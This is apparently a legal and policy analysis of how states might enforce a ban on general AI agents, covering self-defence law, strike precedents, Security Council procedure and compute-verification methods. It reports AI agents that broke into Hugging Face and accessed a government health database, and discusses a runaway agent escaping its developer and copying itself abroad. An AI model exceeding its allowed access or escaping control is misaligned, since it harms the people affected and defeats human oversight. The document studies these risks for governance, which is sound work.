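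The reply is fairly strong as strategy but weak as law. Article 51 of the Charter requires an armed attack, and calling a research program an act of war does not meet that requirement. Hendrycks and Khoja also maintain that MAIM works even if nobody can trace the sabotage. Untraceable sabotage may deter, but a state that claims self-defence has to tell the Security Council what it did, so it can't defend its sabotage in law and also keep it deniable.

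### What Article 51 requires

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member, until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice limited armed attacks to the gravest uses of force, although the United States has never accepted that threshold. The response must be proportionate and necessary, meaning that peaceful alternatives are unavailable or exhausted. The state must report its response to the Council immediately, and the Court added that a failure to report may indicate that the government did not believe it was acting in self-defence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) places the burden of justification on the state that uses force.

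Lawyers disagree most about how early a state may use force in self-defence. In 1837, British forces crossed from Canada into New York and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Governments that accept self-defence before an attack still use Webster's standard as their starting point.

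| When the state uses force | Legal position | Equivalent for an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| After an attack begins | Lawful if necessary and proportionate | State N's agent is disabling another country's power grid and hospitals on its government's orders |
| When an attack is imminent | Lawful according to many states; others require an actual attack | State N has decided on such an operation and is about to launch it |
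| Long before any attack | Unlawful according to most states and lawyers | State N is training a model that could one day carry out such an operation |

An ordinary training run belongs in the last row. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen concluded that China's AI development was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were considering a superpower's whole AI effort, so one commercial project in State N would be even harder to describe as an attack. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticizes the law for covering how wars begin and how states fight them while neglecting the peacetime development of military technology. This criticism supports creating new rules, but it does not suggest that states may already enforce them.

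A government could try to redefine imminence. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that states judge imminence not only by how soon an attack will come, but also by its probability and scale and whether they will have another chance to prevent it. He had terrorist groups in mind, but the point about another chance applies well to AI, because a finished model is easy to copy and hide.

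Still, the test applies only when an adversary intends to attack. A closing window makes a known threat more urgent, but it isn't evidence that a threat exists. State N has threatened nobody, and its developer appears to want customers. In *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity*, Grimal and Pollard propose loosening the rule so that states could act earlier against AI that operates in physical machines, which suggests that the present rule does not allow such early action.

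There is a good reason to keep the requirement of an actual or imminent attack strict. A government that fears extinction will see almost any amount of force as proportionate and almost any delay as reckless, so the conditions of necessity and proportionality would restrain it very little. Only the attack requirement would stop it from acting on fear alone.

### If the AI escapes its makers

Proponents of a ban most fear an accident in which State N's agent escapes its developer's control and harms other countries, without State N having decided to attack anyone. Some lawyers would still call this an armed attack if the damage were severe enough, because they think the definition depends on scale and effects, not intention. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a related shift toward judging states by the effects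 of their autonomous systems and by whether the states could reasonably have foreseen those effects. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 did nothing on the scale of an armed attack, but a more capable system might cause that much damage.

The victim would also have to establish whom it may strike. A state is generally responsible for a private company's conduct only if it directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. In a 2004 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another. On a strict reading, this would not cover an attack by the company or the runaway agent. The United States and several allies reject that reading and have used force against terrorist groups abroad since 2001.

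Supporters of one state acting alone rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Under this doctrine, a state attacked by an armed group from foreign territory may strike the group there without the host government's consent if that government will not or cannot stop it. Brian Egan, then the State Department's Legal Adviser, defended the doctrine in a 2016 speech, which Lawfare published as *State Department Legal Adviser Brian Egan's Speech at ASIL*. The United States used it to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria. Turkey, Canada and Australia have made similar claims, while Mexico and Brazil are among the states that have objected.

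The doctrine extends self-defence to another state's territory only once an attack has happened or is imminent. State N's developer resembles the armed group in that it is private and State N refuses to stop it, but the doctrine does not make training an attack, and State N has no duty to stop a lawful computation. If the agent escaped and crippled foreign hospitals, and State N then refused to shut down the servers it was running on, the victims would have a serious argument under the doctrine for striking those servers. By that time the agent might have copied itself to data centers in a dozen countries, including the victims' own.

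### Necessity and sabotage short of force

International law has another excuse, also called necessity, that does not depend on an attack. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state may breach an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril," and if the breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states concerned. Unlike with a countermeasure, a state can plead necessity against one that has done nothing wrong, so the plea could in principle be used against State N.

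The plea of necessity can cover even distant dangers. In a 1997 case about a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a peril may be imminent even if it is far off, provided that it is certain and inevitable. Hungary lost because the environmental damage it feared was uncertain. A government acting against State N would have the same problem, since experts disagree about whether the finished agent would be dangerous. A state that was training powerful agents itself would also have difficulty, because a state that contributed to the peril cannot use the plea.

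Necessity also cannot excuse aggression, which is prohibited by a peremptory norm. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that had run aground outside British waters, to burn off its oil, and no government protested. The Commission later cited the case as an example of necessity. But the owners had given up on the ship, and it was not in another state's territory. The plea might excuse breaking into the developer's network, possibly with a duty to pay compensation, but it would be a poor defence for bombing the building.

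A cyber operation might not need a legal excuse. Corn and Jensen examined whether the United States could lawfully poison the data used to train Chinese AI systems. They think such an operation is unlikely to amount to a use of force, and that a carefully designed one might not count as prohibited intervention either. Intervention requires coercion, so they would ask whether the operation is meant to dictate China's choices. Many argue that Stuxnet, which wrecked machinery, was a use of force, but according to Corn and Jensen no state has said so.

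Their distinction is a problem for anyone who wants to enforce a ban. Quiet sabotage that leaves the developer with a disappointing model may not be coercive in their sense, but it gives other developers no warning. Sabotage with the message "stop or we will do it again" could deter them, but it comes much closer to prohibited intervention. France and several other governments go further than Corn and Jensen and hold that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty even without coercion. Britain does not recognize such a rule.

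### From Osirak to the war with Iran

Governments have attacked unfinished weapons programs before. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq intended to build bombs for use against it and that a later strike on a working reactor would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The argument for stopping an AI project before training ends is very similar.

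Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and found Iraq entitled to redress. The United States voted in favor. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* quotes the U.S. statement, which pointed to the "absence of any evidence" that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack. The United States added that even the capacity to destroy another state is not a sufficient basis for force. If that is true of a reactor in a hostile country, it must be true of a cluster of chips in State N. The Council imposed no sanctions on Israel, however, and Iraq went on to expand its nuclear weapons work in secret.

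On September 6, 2007, Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria, an attack it did not acknowledge until 2018. Syria described the building as a disused military site and cleared away the remains. The Security Council took no action, and hardly any government protested. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Its director had earlier criticized Israel for bombing before inspectors could establish the facts. The operation set back Syria's nuclear program without starting a war, so it is probably the best example for supporters of unilateral action. It is a weak legal precedent, because Israel claimed no right at the time that other states could accept or reject.

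Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, calling Iran's nuclear program an imminent threat to Israel's existence. The IAEA's Board had found Iran non-compliant the day before. On June 22, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. In a letter to the Security Council five days later, it based its legal case on the collective self-defence of Israel, which Just Security called the "load bearing element." That argument depends on an earlier Iranian armed attack on Israel, and the United States did not specify one in the letter. The G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while the BRICS group, which includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, condemned the strikes on Iran as a violation of international law.

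President Trump claimed that the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear sites. Eight months later, on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, partly over the same nuclear program. The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026) reports that the opening attacks came days after inconclusive talks and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said the aims were to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and to keep it from a nuclear weapon. He also urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

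*The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) reported that both attackers invoked Article 51. In the *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (United States, 2026), US ambassador Michael Waltz called the war the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict" and argued that anyone judging how imminent the threat was had to consider Iran's conduct since 1979. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026), an advocacy paper of the same date, defended the attack as pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent threat.

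The US government soon dropped that argument. In *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, published on April 21, 2026, State Department Legal Adviser Reed Rubinstein wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence." He argued instead that the conflict had continued since at least June 2025, so the United States did not have to show again that force was necessary and proportionate. He went further in a footnote, maintaining that the last effective opportunity to protect civilians from a regime like Iran's would come before it obtained a nuclear weapon.

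Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, by a lawyer who used to help draft such letters, rejected the idea that an existing conflict can justify a new attack. Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make the 2022 invasion lawful. There were also good factual objections. Trump had declared the 2025 war over, and the April statement identified no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States since then. The head of the US National Counterterrorism Center had resigned in March, writing that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation." Omani mediators had expected technical talks to resume the following week, so it is hard to accept that the United States had exhausted peaceful means.

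The UN Secretary-General and many governments condemned the attack, although most states did not clearly take a side. Spain and, at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States. The Security Council passed a resolution condemning Iran's retaliatory strikes on Gulf states. A ceasefire and a memorandum to end the war had broken down by July, and a crisis over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz continues in December 2026. By November the Pentagon put the military cost to the United States at $48.3 billion.

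A state that wanted to attack State N could use very little of the American case, because it would have no earlier conflict with State N to resume and no record of attacks to cite. It could cite only the footnote, which is about a "self-avowedly hostile actor" with ballistic missiles.

### Whether practice is changing the law

Repeated attacks can change customary law only if other states come to accept them as lawful. Reactions to Israel's attacks have certainly softened. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak, nearly everyone ignored the one in Syria, and in 2025 the G7 openly sided with Israel. A government planning a strike on a data center might reasonably expect to escape punishment, particularly if the target had few allies.

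However, a state can escape punishment without having had a right to act. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by appealing to the rule's exceptions. Washington has done this repeatedly. According to Just Security, the United States has never adopted a theory of preventive self-defence, and even in 2003 it based the invasion of Iraq on earlier Security Council resolutions. In 2026 it relied on a strained account of the facts rather than openly claiming that states may attack distant threats. Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* lists the Iran strikes and the US seizure of Venezuela's president among recent challenges to legal orthodoxy, but describes reports of international law's death as exaggerated.

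So far, states are mostly breaking the rule, and other states are tolerating the breaches more often. The 2026 footnote is the clearest sign that the rule itself could change. If other governments repeated its reasoning and few objected, states might eventually accept a right to strike at the last effective opportunity, at least against nuclear programs.

Supporters of a ban should be wary of seeking that right. Khachatryan, in a critique of the Iran war, warned that "every precedent accepted becomes a precedent available," including to China and Russia. The most advanced agents run in American data centers, so if the United States claimed that fear of a rival's AI justified an attack, it would give China a legal argument for bombing Virginia, even before anyone bombed State N. In 2004 a panel of former ministers and officials appointed by the UN Secretary-General warned of unilateral preventive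 force that "allowing one to so act is to allow all." It advised states with good evidence for preventive action to take it to the Security Council.

### State N and a single attacker

Suppose one state's intelligence service discovers State N's training run on day 30, and that state acts without consulting anyone. It could fire missiles within seven days, weeks before the coalition could act. It tries sabotage first, because that is easier to deny and less likely to kill anyone. On day 40, its hackers begin corrupting the model. The developer notices on day 52, returns to the copy it saved on day 40, and disconnects the cluster from the internet, so the sabotage has delayed State N by twelve days.

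On day 55, the attacking state publicly gives State N 72 hours to stop. State N refuses, and the developer sends a copy of the partly trained model to another city. Missiles destroy the data center on day 58. Nobody had to share intelligence, wait for inspectors or win a vote, and no other route has stopped the computation with so little delay. But the saved model contains 46 days of useful training. If the developer can find a similar cluster, it needs another 104 days to finish, and it will probably hide the new site better.

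The attacking state reports to the Security Council the same evening and claims self-defence. It can describe what the agent might have done, but it cannot point to an armed attack by State N or any sign that State N was planning one. State N has itself suffered an armed attack, because missiles have hit its territory, so it may use necessary and proportionate force in response and ask other states for help. Iran warned of such a response before the 2026 war, telling the UN in a letter published by Eghtesad Online (2026) that if attacked it would treat all of the hostile force's bases in the region as legitimate targets. State N's protector could offer little more than its veto until day 58, but it now has a lawful ground to fight.

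## Who decides that the ban has been broken, and how quickly

The single attacker destroyed State N's data center on day 58, a week before a treaty body's board would have voted on the evidence. It was faster because it did not have to convince other governments, and a member of a coalition on the MIRI model would not have to either. The Security Council and a treaty body take longer because other governments have to weigh the evidence and vote. Those steps catch mistakes, but State N's developer keeps training in the meantime.

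### From first report to coercion

Three past cases give a rough idea of how long the UN's procedures take. The table gives times in days, starting from the invasion of Kuwait, the first protests in Libya and the first public report of Iran's undeclared nuclear sites.

| Case | Day 0 | Finding | First sanctions | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | August 2, 1990 | Same day | 4 days | Authorized after 119 days, used after 168 |
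| Libya | February 15, 2011 | 11 days | 11 days | Authorized after 30 days, used after 32 |
| Iran | August 14, 2002 | 1,137 days | 1,592 days | Never authorized |

After Libyan security forces fired on protesters in 2011, the UN Security Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo, travel bans and asset freezes on February 26. On March 17 it authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, by ten votes to none, with Russia, China and three other members abstaining. The Security Council acted before the inquiry ordered by the UN Human Rights Council was finished. Its evidence included news reports, statements from Libyan diplomats who had turned against their government, and Gaddafi's public threats against Benghazi. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the British government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated.

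In Iran's case, an exiled opposition group revealed two nuclear sites, and inspectors then had to work out what Iran had built and whether it should have told them about it. Negotiations also took up part of the three years before the finding.

A foreign service discovers the run in State N on day 30, when the developer has 120 days left. If the Council moved as fast as it did over Libya, sanctions would begin on day 41 and air strikes on day 62. If it moved as it did over Kuwait, sanctions would begin on day 34, but force would come 48 days after the developer had finished. If the case moved as slowly as Iran's, the developer could complete this run and six more of the same length before anyone made a finding.

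The three cases are not a representative sample, and the Council's speed depended on whether its permanent members agreed as well as on how clear the facts were. An invasion is much easier to see than a training run, and Libya's violence was on television. The count for Iran starts from a public disclosure, while State N's starts from a secret one. But Iran resembles State N most, because it is the only one of the three in which outsiders had to establish what a government was building, and that case took by far the longest.

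### The 2003 invasion of Iraq

Governments that refuse to wait for inspectors can be badly wrong. UN inspectors had been out of Iraq since December 1998. When Iraq agreed in September 2002 to let them return, US officials warned that it was stalling, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. On November 8, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441 (UN 2002), which decided that Iraq was in "material breach" of its duty to disarm and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to declare its weapons programs. Inspectors could enter any site, including presidential palaces, and interview scientists without an Iraqi official present. If they reported obstruction, the Council would meet at once to "consider the situation."

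All fifteen members could vote for this text because it did not settle who would decide on war. The US ambassador said it contained no "hidden triggers," but added that it did not stop any country from defending itself or enforcing earlier resolutions. The British ambassador said the matter would return to the Council for discussion if Iraq failed to disarm. Mexico insisted that force needed the Council's explicit authorization in advance. Syria said permanent members had assured it that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext for an attack.

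Inspections in Iraq began on November 27 and lasted 111 days, nine fewer than State N's developer needs to finish. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA handled nuclear questions. Blix told reporters that Iraq's declaration contained "relatively little" evidence about its weapons programs, according to UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*. In January he reported that Iraq had rebuilt missile-motor production equipment that inspectors had destroyed in the 1990s, according to the UN.

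On February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Council satellite pictures and played intercepted conversations. He said that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons and had tried to buy aluminum tubes for enriching uranium. Blix (2003) replied nine days later, in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, when inspectors had been at work for eleven weeks. Powell had cited truck movements at a munitions site as evidence that Iraq was clearing it before an inspection, but Blix thought they could just as easily have been routine.

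By March 7, the inspectors had tested more of the claims. Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA told the Council that Iraq had wanted the tubes for rockets, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Iraq had begun destroying missiles that flew farther than allowed and had destroyed 34 by then, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Blix welcomed Iraq's better cooperation but said its value depended on how many open questions it answered, PBS (2003) reported. He did not say that Iraq had disarmed. He expected the remaining work to take months, not weeks or years, according to the UN.

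The United States, Britain and Spain wanted the Council to declare that Iraq had missed its final chance. Their draft, which CBS News published, relied partly on the rule in resolution 1441 that false statements by Iraq would be a further material breach. They could not find nine votes, France threatened a veto, and they withdrew the draft on March 17. The inspectors left the next day. On March 19, hours before the war began, Blix gave the Council his plan for the remaining work, as he recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003).

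Without a new authorization, the United States and Britain again argued, as they had in 1998, that Iraq's ceasefire violations had revived the 1990 authorization. The argument was somewhat stronger this time because the Council had found a "material breach," the legal term for a violation serious enough to end an agreement. But the same resolution offered Iraq another chance and arranged for the Council to meet again if Iraq wasted it, so the natural reading is that the Council would then decide what to do. Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, privately advised on March 7 that a second resolution would be the safest legal course, although he thought there was a reasonable case without one. Ten days later he told Parliament that the authority had revived and did not mention his doubts.

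After the invasion, more than a thousand specialists, mostly American, searched Iraq and concluded in 2004 that it had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. They also found some old chemical shells, and signs that Saddam Hussein hoped to restart his programs once sanctions ended. In 2005, a US presidential commission found that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

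The claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, who later admitted that he had made it up. German intelligence had passed his reports to the Americans, so two services could appear to confirm each other while relying on one man. This weakens the case for letting a coalition decide whether the ban has been broken, because agreement between intelligence services is supposed to guard against false accusations. Agreement gives little protection unless the services know that their evidence comes from different sources, and they are usually reluctant to reveal their sources.

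### Why evidence about AI is harder to judge

The inspectors in Iraq could at least recognize a chemical shell on sight, but an AI chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a prohibited agent. Even a permitted model may be able to do research toward a prohibited one. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI companies could easily extend their filters to block such research, but would have great difficulty proving to outside inspectors that the filters cover everything.

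Whether a system is "general" or an "agent" is also a matter of degree. A program that works alone for five minutes may count as a tool, and one that works alone for a month probably does not, but there is no obvious line between them. MIRI points out that capabilities grow in small steps and that even developers cannot predict them well. A government could always say that its newest system was only slightly better than the last one.

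Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore rely on a limit on computing operations, as the MIRI draft does, but experts disagree about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals, of which one starts its prohibition at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would break the MIRI limit but would not even need a license under Aguirre's limits on training.

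Inspectors also have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centers with about 10,000 H100s or more, because of their cooling equipment. But State N's developer has only a few hundred H100s, and a hundred fit into a twelve-meter container that looks ordinary from outside.

Electricity records might reveal smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that sixteen H100s and their cooling continuously use as much power as twenty American homes. But about 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use at least that much on average. Parshall expects that in many scenarios, inspectors would have to visit about 30,000 places a year to find covert networks of small sites within two years. US workplace safety inspectors visit roughly as many. Two years would be soon enough to catch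 a single site with sixteen H100s, because Scher and colleagues expect such a site to take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But two years would be far too slow for State N, which would not share its electricity records anyway.

Inspectors have a much better chance of detecting prohibited training once they can reach the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power supply and distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used the chips' own readings and reached 98.2 percent accuracy across nine types of chip, but did considerably worse against some operators who disguised their training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip doing permitted work and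 flagged anything that looked different. This method caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples of prohibited training, including disguised training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Kimpson tested one chip and a very small model. If each of 300 chips gave false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive about 800 a day. They could ignore most of these by responding only when many chips raised an alarm at once, but a test on one chip cannot show how well that would work.

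### False alarms and the standard of proof

When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate test can flag more innocent sites than guilty ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments suspect 100 sites, 2 of which are breaking the ban, and that their test is right 90 percent of the time for guilty and innocent sites alike. On average, it flags 1.8 of the 2 violators (0.9 × 2) and 9.8 of the 98 innocent sites (0.1 × 98), so only about 16 percent of the 11.6 alarms are correct.

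A second test of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. On average, both tests would flag the same 1.62 violators and 0.98 innocent sites, so 62 percent of the sites flagged twice would be violators. Requiring a third test to agree raises that share to 94 percent, but more than a quarter of the violators would then pass at least one test and escape. The improvement disappears if the tests share a flaw, as the German and American reports on Iraq did.

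How sure a government should be that the ban has been broken depends on what it plans to do in response, and no court or treaty has set a standard for AI. The MIRI draft sets nearly the same standard for a surprise inspection, which requires "credible information," as for an attack, which requires "credible evidence." The International Court of Justice has required stronger evidence for the use of force. In 2003 it rejected the United States' claim that it had acted in self-defence when it attacked Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s. The Court found the evidence that Iran had laid a mine that hit an American warship "highly suggestive, but not conclusive."

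A sensible rule would demand more certainty for measures that do more harm:

| Measure | Reasonable standard | Invented example that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and requests for access | Credible evidence | One alarm, 16 percent true |
| Pausing a run, suspending chip licenses, freezing assets | More likely than not | Two independent alarms, 62 percent true |
| Destructive sabotage or military strikes | Clear and convincing evidence | Three independent alarms, 94 percent true |

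Supporters of a ban could object that the stakes justify acting on much weaker evidence. If a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a mistaken strike, striking has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of a violation is above 1 in 101. By that reasoning, governments should bomb every site in the example that fails a single test, although about five in six of those sites have done nothing wrong. But this calculation compares striking only with doing nothing. A pause followed by an inspection would stop most of those violations and do a small fraction of the harm. The factor of 100 is also a guess, and under the faster routes, the government that wants to attack would be making it.

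### Making slow procedures faster

Permanent inspectors would save the most time. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would monitor declared chip clusters continuously, so they would already have information when a member was accused. The member would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council then called for a surprise inspection, the member would have to open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could be inside about a week after the first complaint, provided that the United States and China both agreed to send them. But the draft allows only twenty surprise inspections a year in any one country, so that country's own police and regulators would do most of the searching for small sites.

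The draft also requires an owner to switch off a cluster if inspectors cannot establish what it is doing, and to keep it off until they can. This is a good rule because it gives the owner a reason to help the inspectors, whereas under an ordinary burden of proof the owner would gain by keeping them confused.

Governments could also agree in advance on what sets off a response. A refusal to admit inspectors is much easier to prove than a training run, and resolution 1441 treated Iraq's failure to cooperate as a breach in itself. But a refusal is weak evidence of what a state is hiding. Saddam Hussein appears to have left it unclear whether he had banned weapons partly to deter Iran, and State N's developer may just be protecting trade secrets. A refusal could reasonably lead to automatic sanctions or a suspended license, but not to a strike. A trigger based on the number of computing operations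 used in training needs regular revision as training methods improve, so whoever revises it gains considerable power over what counts as a violation.

A mistaken accusation does less harm if the response can be undone. Three hundred H100s cost about $9 million at 2025 prices. If they last four years, ten idle days would cost their owner roughly $65,000 in lost use, which the accusing governments could repay if they were wrong. A ten-day pause from day 40 would give inspectors time to examine State N's chips with 110 days of training still to go. It would be difficult to make State N accept the pause unless its chips needed a license that others could refuse to renew.

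Some governments will still want to act first and justify themselves later. That can work for a pause if the acting government has to present its evidence within days and lift the pause if a panel without its own representatives is not convinced. It is a poor safeguard for a strike, because a later review cannot undo the destruction or bring back the people killed. Review can also come very late. The main British inquiry into the Iraq war reported in 2016, thirteen years after the invasion. It found that the government had presented its judgments about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty, and nobody lost office over it. Under the MIRI draft, a government that carried out a strike could block even a finding like this if it sat on the Executive Council.

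### Tests that governments could run now

Much of this disagreement is about how often inspectors would be wrong, and governments could measure that before any ban exists. American and Chinese engineers could monitor several hundred chips of different makes in working data centers for some months while another team tried to hide training from them. They would need to publish the false alarms as well as the successes, and to check the monitors, since Kimpson found that a monitor set up with bad recordings can miss training without showing any sign of failure.

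If the trial showed that inspectors caught 99 percent of violations and wrongly accused one innocent site in a thousand, about 95 percent of the alarms in the invented example would be true. A single test would then be nearly enough to settle an accusation against a site that inspectors could enter. Hidden sites would remain a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think that perhaps a million AI chips are unaccounted for, and that nobody can yet rule out a concealed data center with 10,000 or more H100s.

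## What happens when the violator or its ally holds a veto

The resolution against State N would have failed even with better inspections. Suppose inspectors had been certain of the violation and the sponsors had put their draft to the Security Council on day 61. Eleven members would have voted in favor, but State N's protector would have vetoed it, with 89 days left in the developer's training run.

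The violator could easily be a permanent member, because the United States and China lead in AI and each has a veto. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, an American company. They took about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). That September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). If Australia had asked the Council to order a halt to such agents, the United States could have vetoed the order.

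The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly avoids the problem of a violator holding a veto. The five nuclear powers it recognizes are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, so the Council has only had to enforce nuclear restraint against other countries. A worldwide ban on general AI agents would have to restrain the permanent members too, and the Council has never imposed sanctions on any of them.

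### When a party to a dispute must abstain

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) quotes the aim as preventing a member from being "party, judge and jury at the same time." But the rule does not apply to votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. If China accused the United States of breaking the ban, the United States would have to abstain on a recommendation to admit inspectors, but it could then refuse to admit them and veto the sanctions.

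Even this limited duty has fallen out of use. Security Council Report counted only six members that had ever observed it, the last being Argentina in 1960. When Russia vetoed a Chapter VI draft on Ukraine in 2014, nobody in the Council raised the rule. Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* called abstention "obligatory in theory but voluntary in practice." Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 renewed interest in the rule, as in Kato's *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (2025). Reviving the rule might still not stop State N's protector from casting a veto, because Council members have argued over whether a state that gives substantial support to another is itself a party to the dispute and have never settled the question.

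A permanent member can also dispute what kind of vote the Council is taking. Nobody can veto a procedural decision, but a permanent member can veto the decision to treat a proposal as procedural. The United Nations' *Article 27* lists a case from May 1948, after communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union used this double veto to stop a subcommittee that would only have gathered evidence.

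The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is an example of a treaty that leaves complaints to the Security Council. A suggestion during the negotiations that the permanent members waive their veto over investigations was not adopted. Russia made the first formal complaint in October 2022, alleging that the United States and Ukraine were running a biological weapons program. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained, several of them because they found Russia's evidence too weak. The proposal would have failed even without a veto, but neither Russia, the accuser, nor the United States, one of the accused, abstained.

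### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States once proposed removing the veto for violations of international nuclear controls. On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and license the rest. Governments would agree on penalties in advance, including penalties for running a dangerous project without a license.

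Baruch (1946) said in *The Baruch Plan* that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." His main argument was that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb in twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret, which he thought left too little time for a long debate. There is even less time in State N's case, because its developer needs only five months.

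Under the plan, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to begin with disarmament. Five days after Baruch's speech, it proposed a convention requiring governments to destroy their atomic weapons within three months and to pass laws punishing violations within six.

The commission adopted Baruch's principles on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, objected to the veto clause, saying it contradicted the Charter and undermined the Security Council. But Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make their own decisions by majority vote, so the two sides were closer on inspection than on punishment.

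In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko argued that international control of atomic energy made no sense unless atomic weapons were banned first. He called the American proposal "a sort of international trust" under US control. Six days later, the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the UN Atomic Energy Commission's work. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

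The veto clause was only one reason the Baruch Plan failed. The Soviet Union, which was well on the way to building its own bomb, would have had to open its mines and factories while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Still, the clause made refusal easier. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates privately called it "unrealistic." Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, thought the promise of swift punishment added nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rules.

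An AI ban could face the same dispute about sequence. The MIRI draft would leave existing models in use, so the country with the best models when the treaty began would keep them. If that country were the United States, China could object, much as Gromyko did, that it had to accept controls while its rival kept the advantage.

### What the permanent members wanted in 2026

On September 23, 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his government "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift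 toward global governance," the Center on International Cooperation reported.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework based on broad consensus, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. He also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology. Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, preferred specialized forums to the Council, the legal news agency RAPSI reported. He insisted on consensus and said states decide for themselves how to keep AI under human control.

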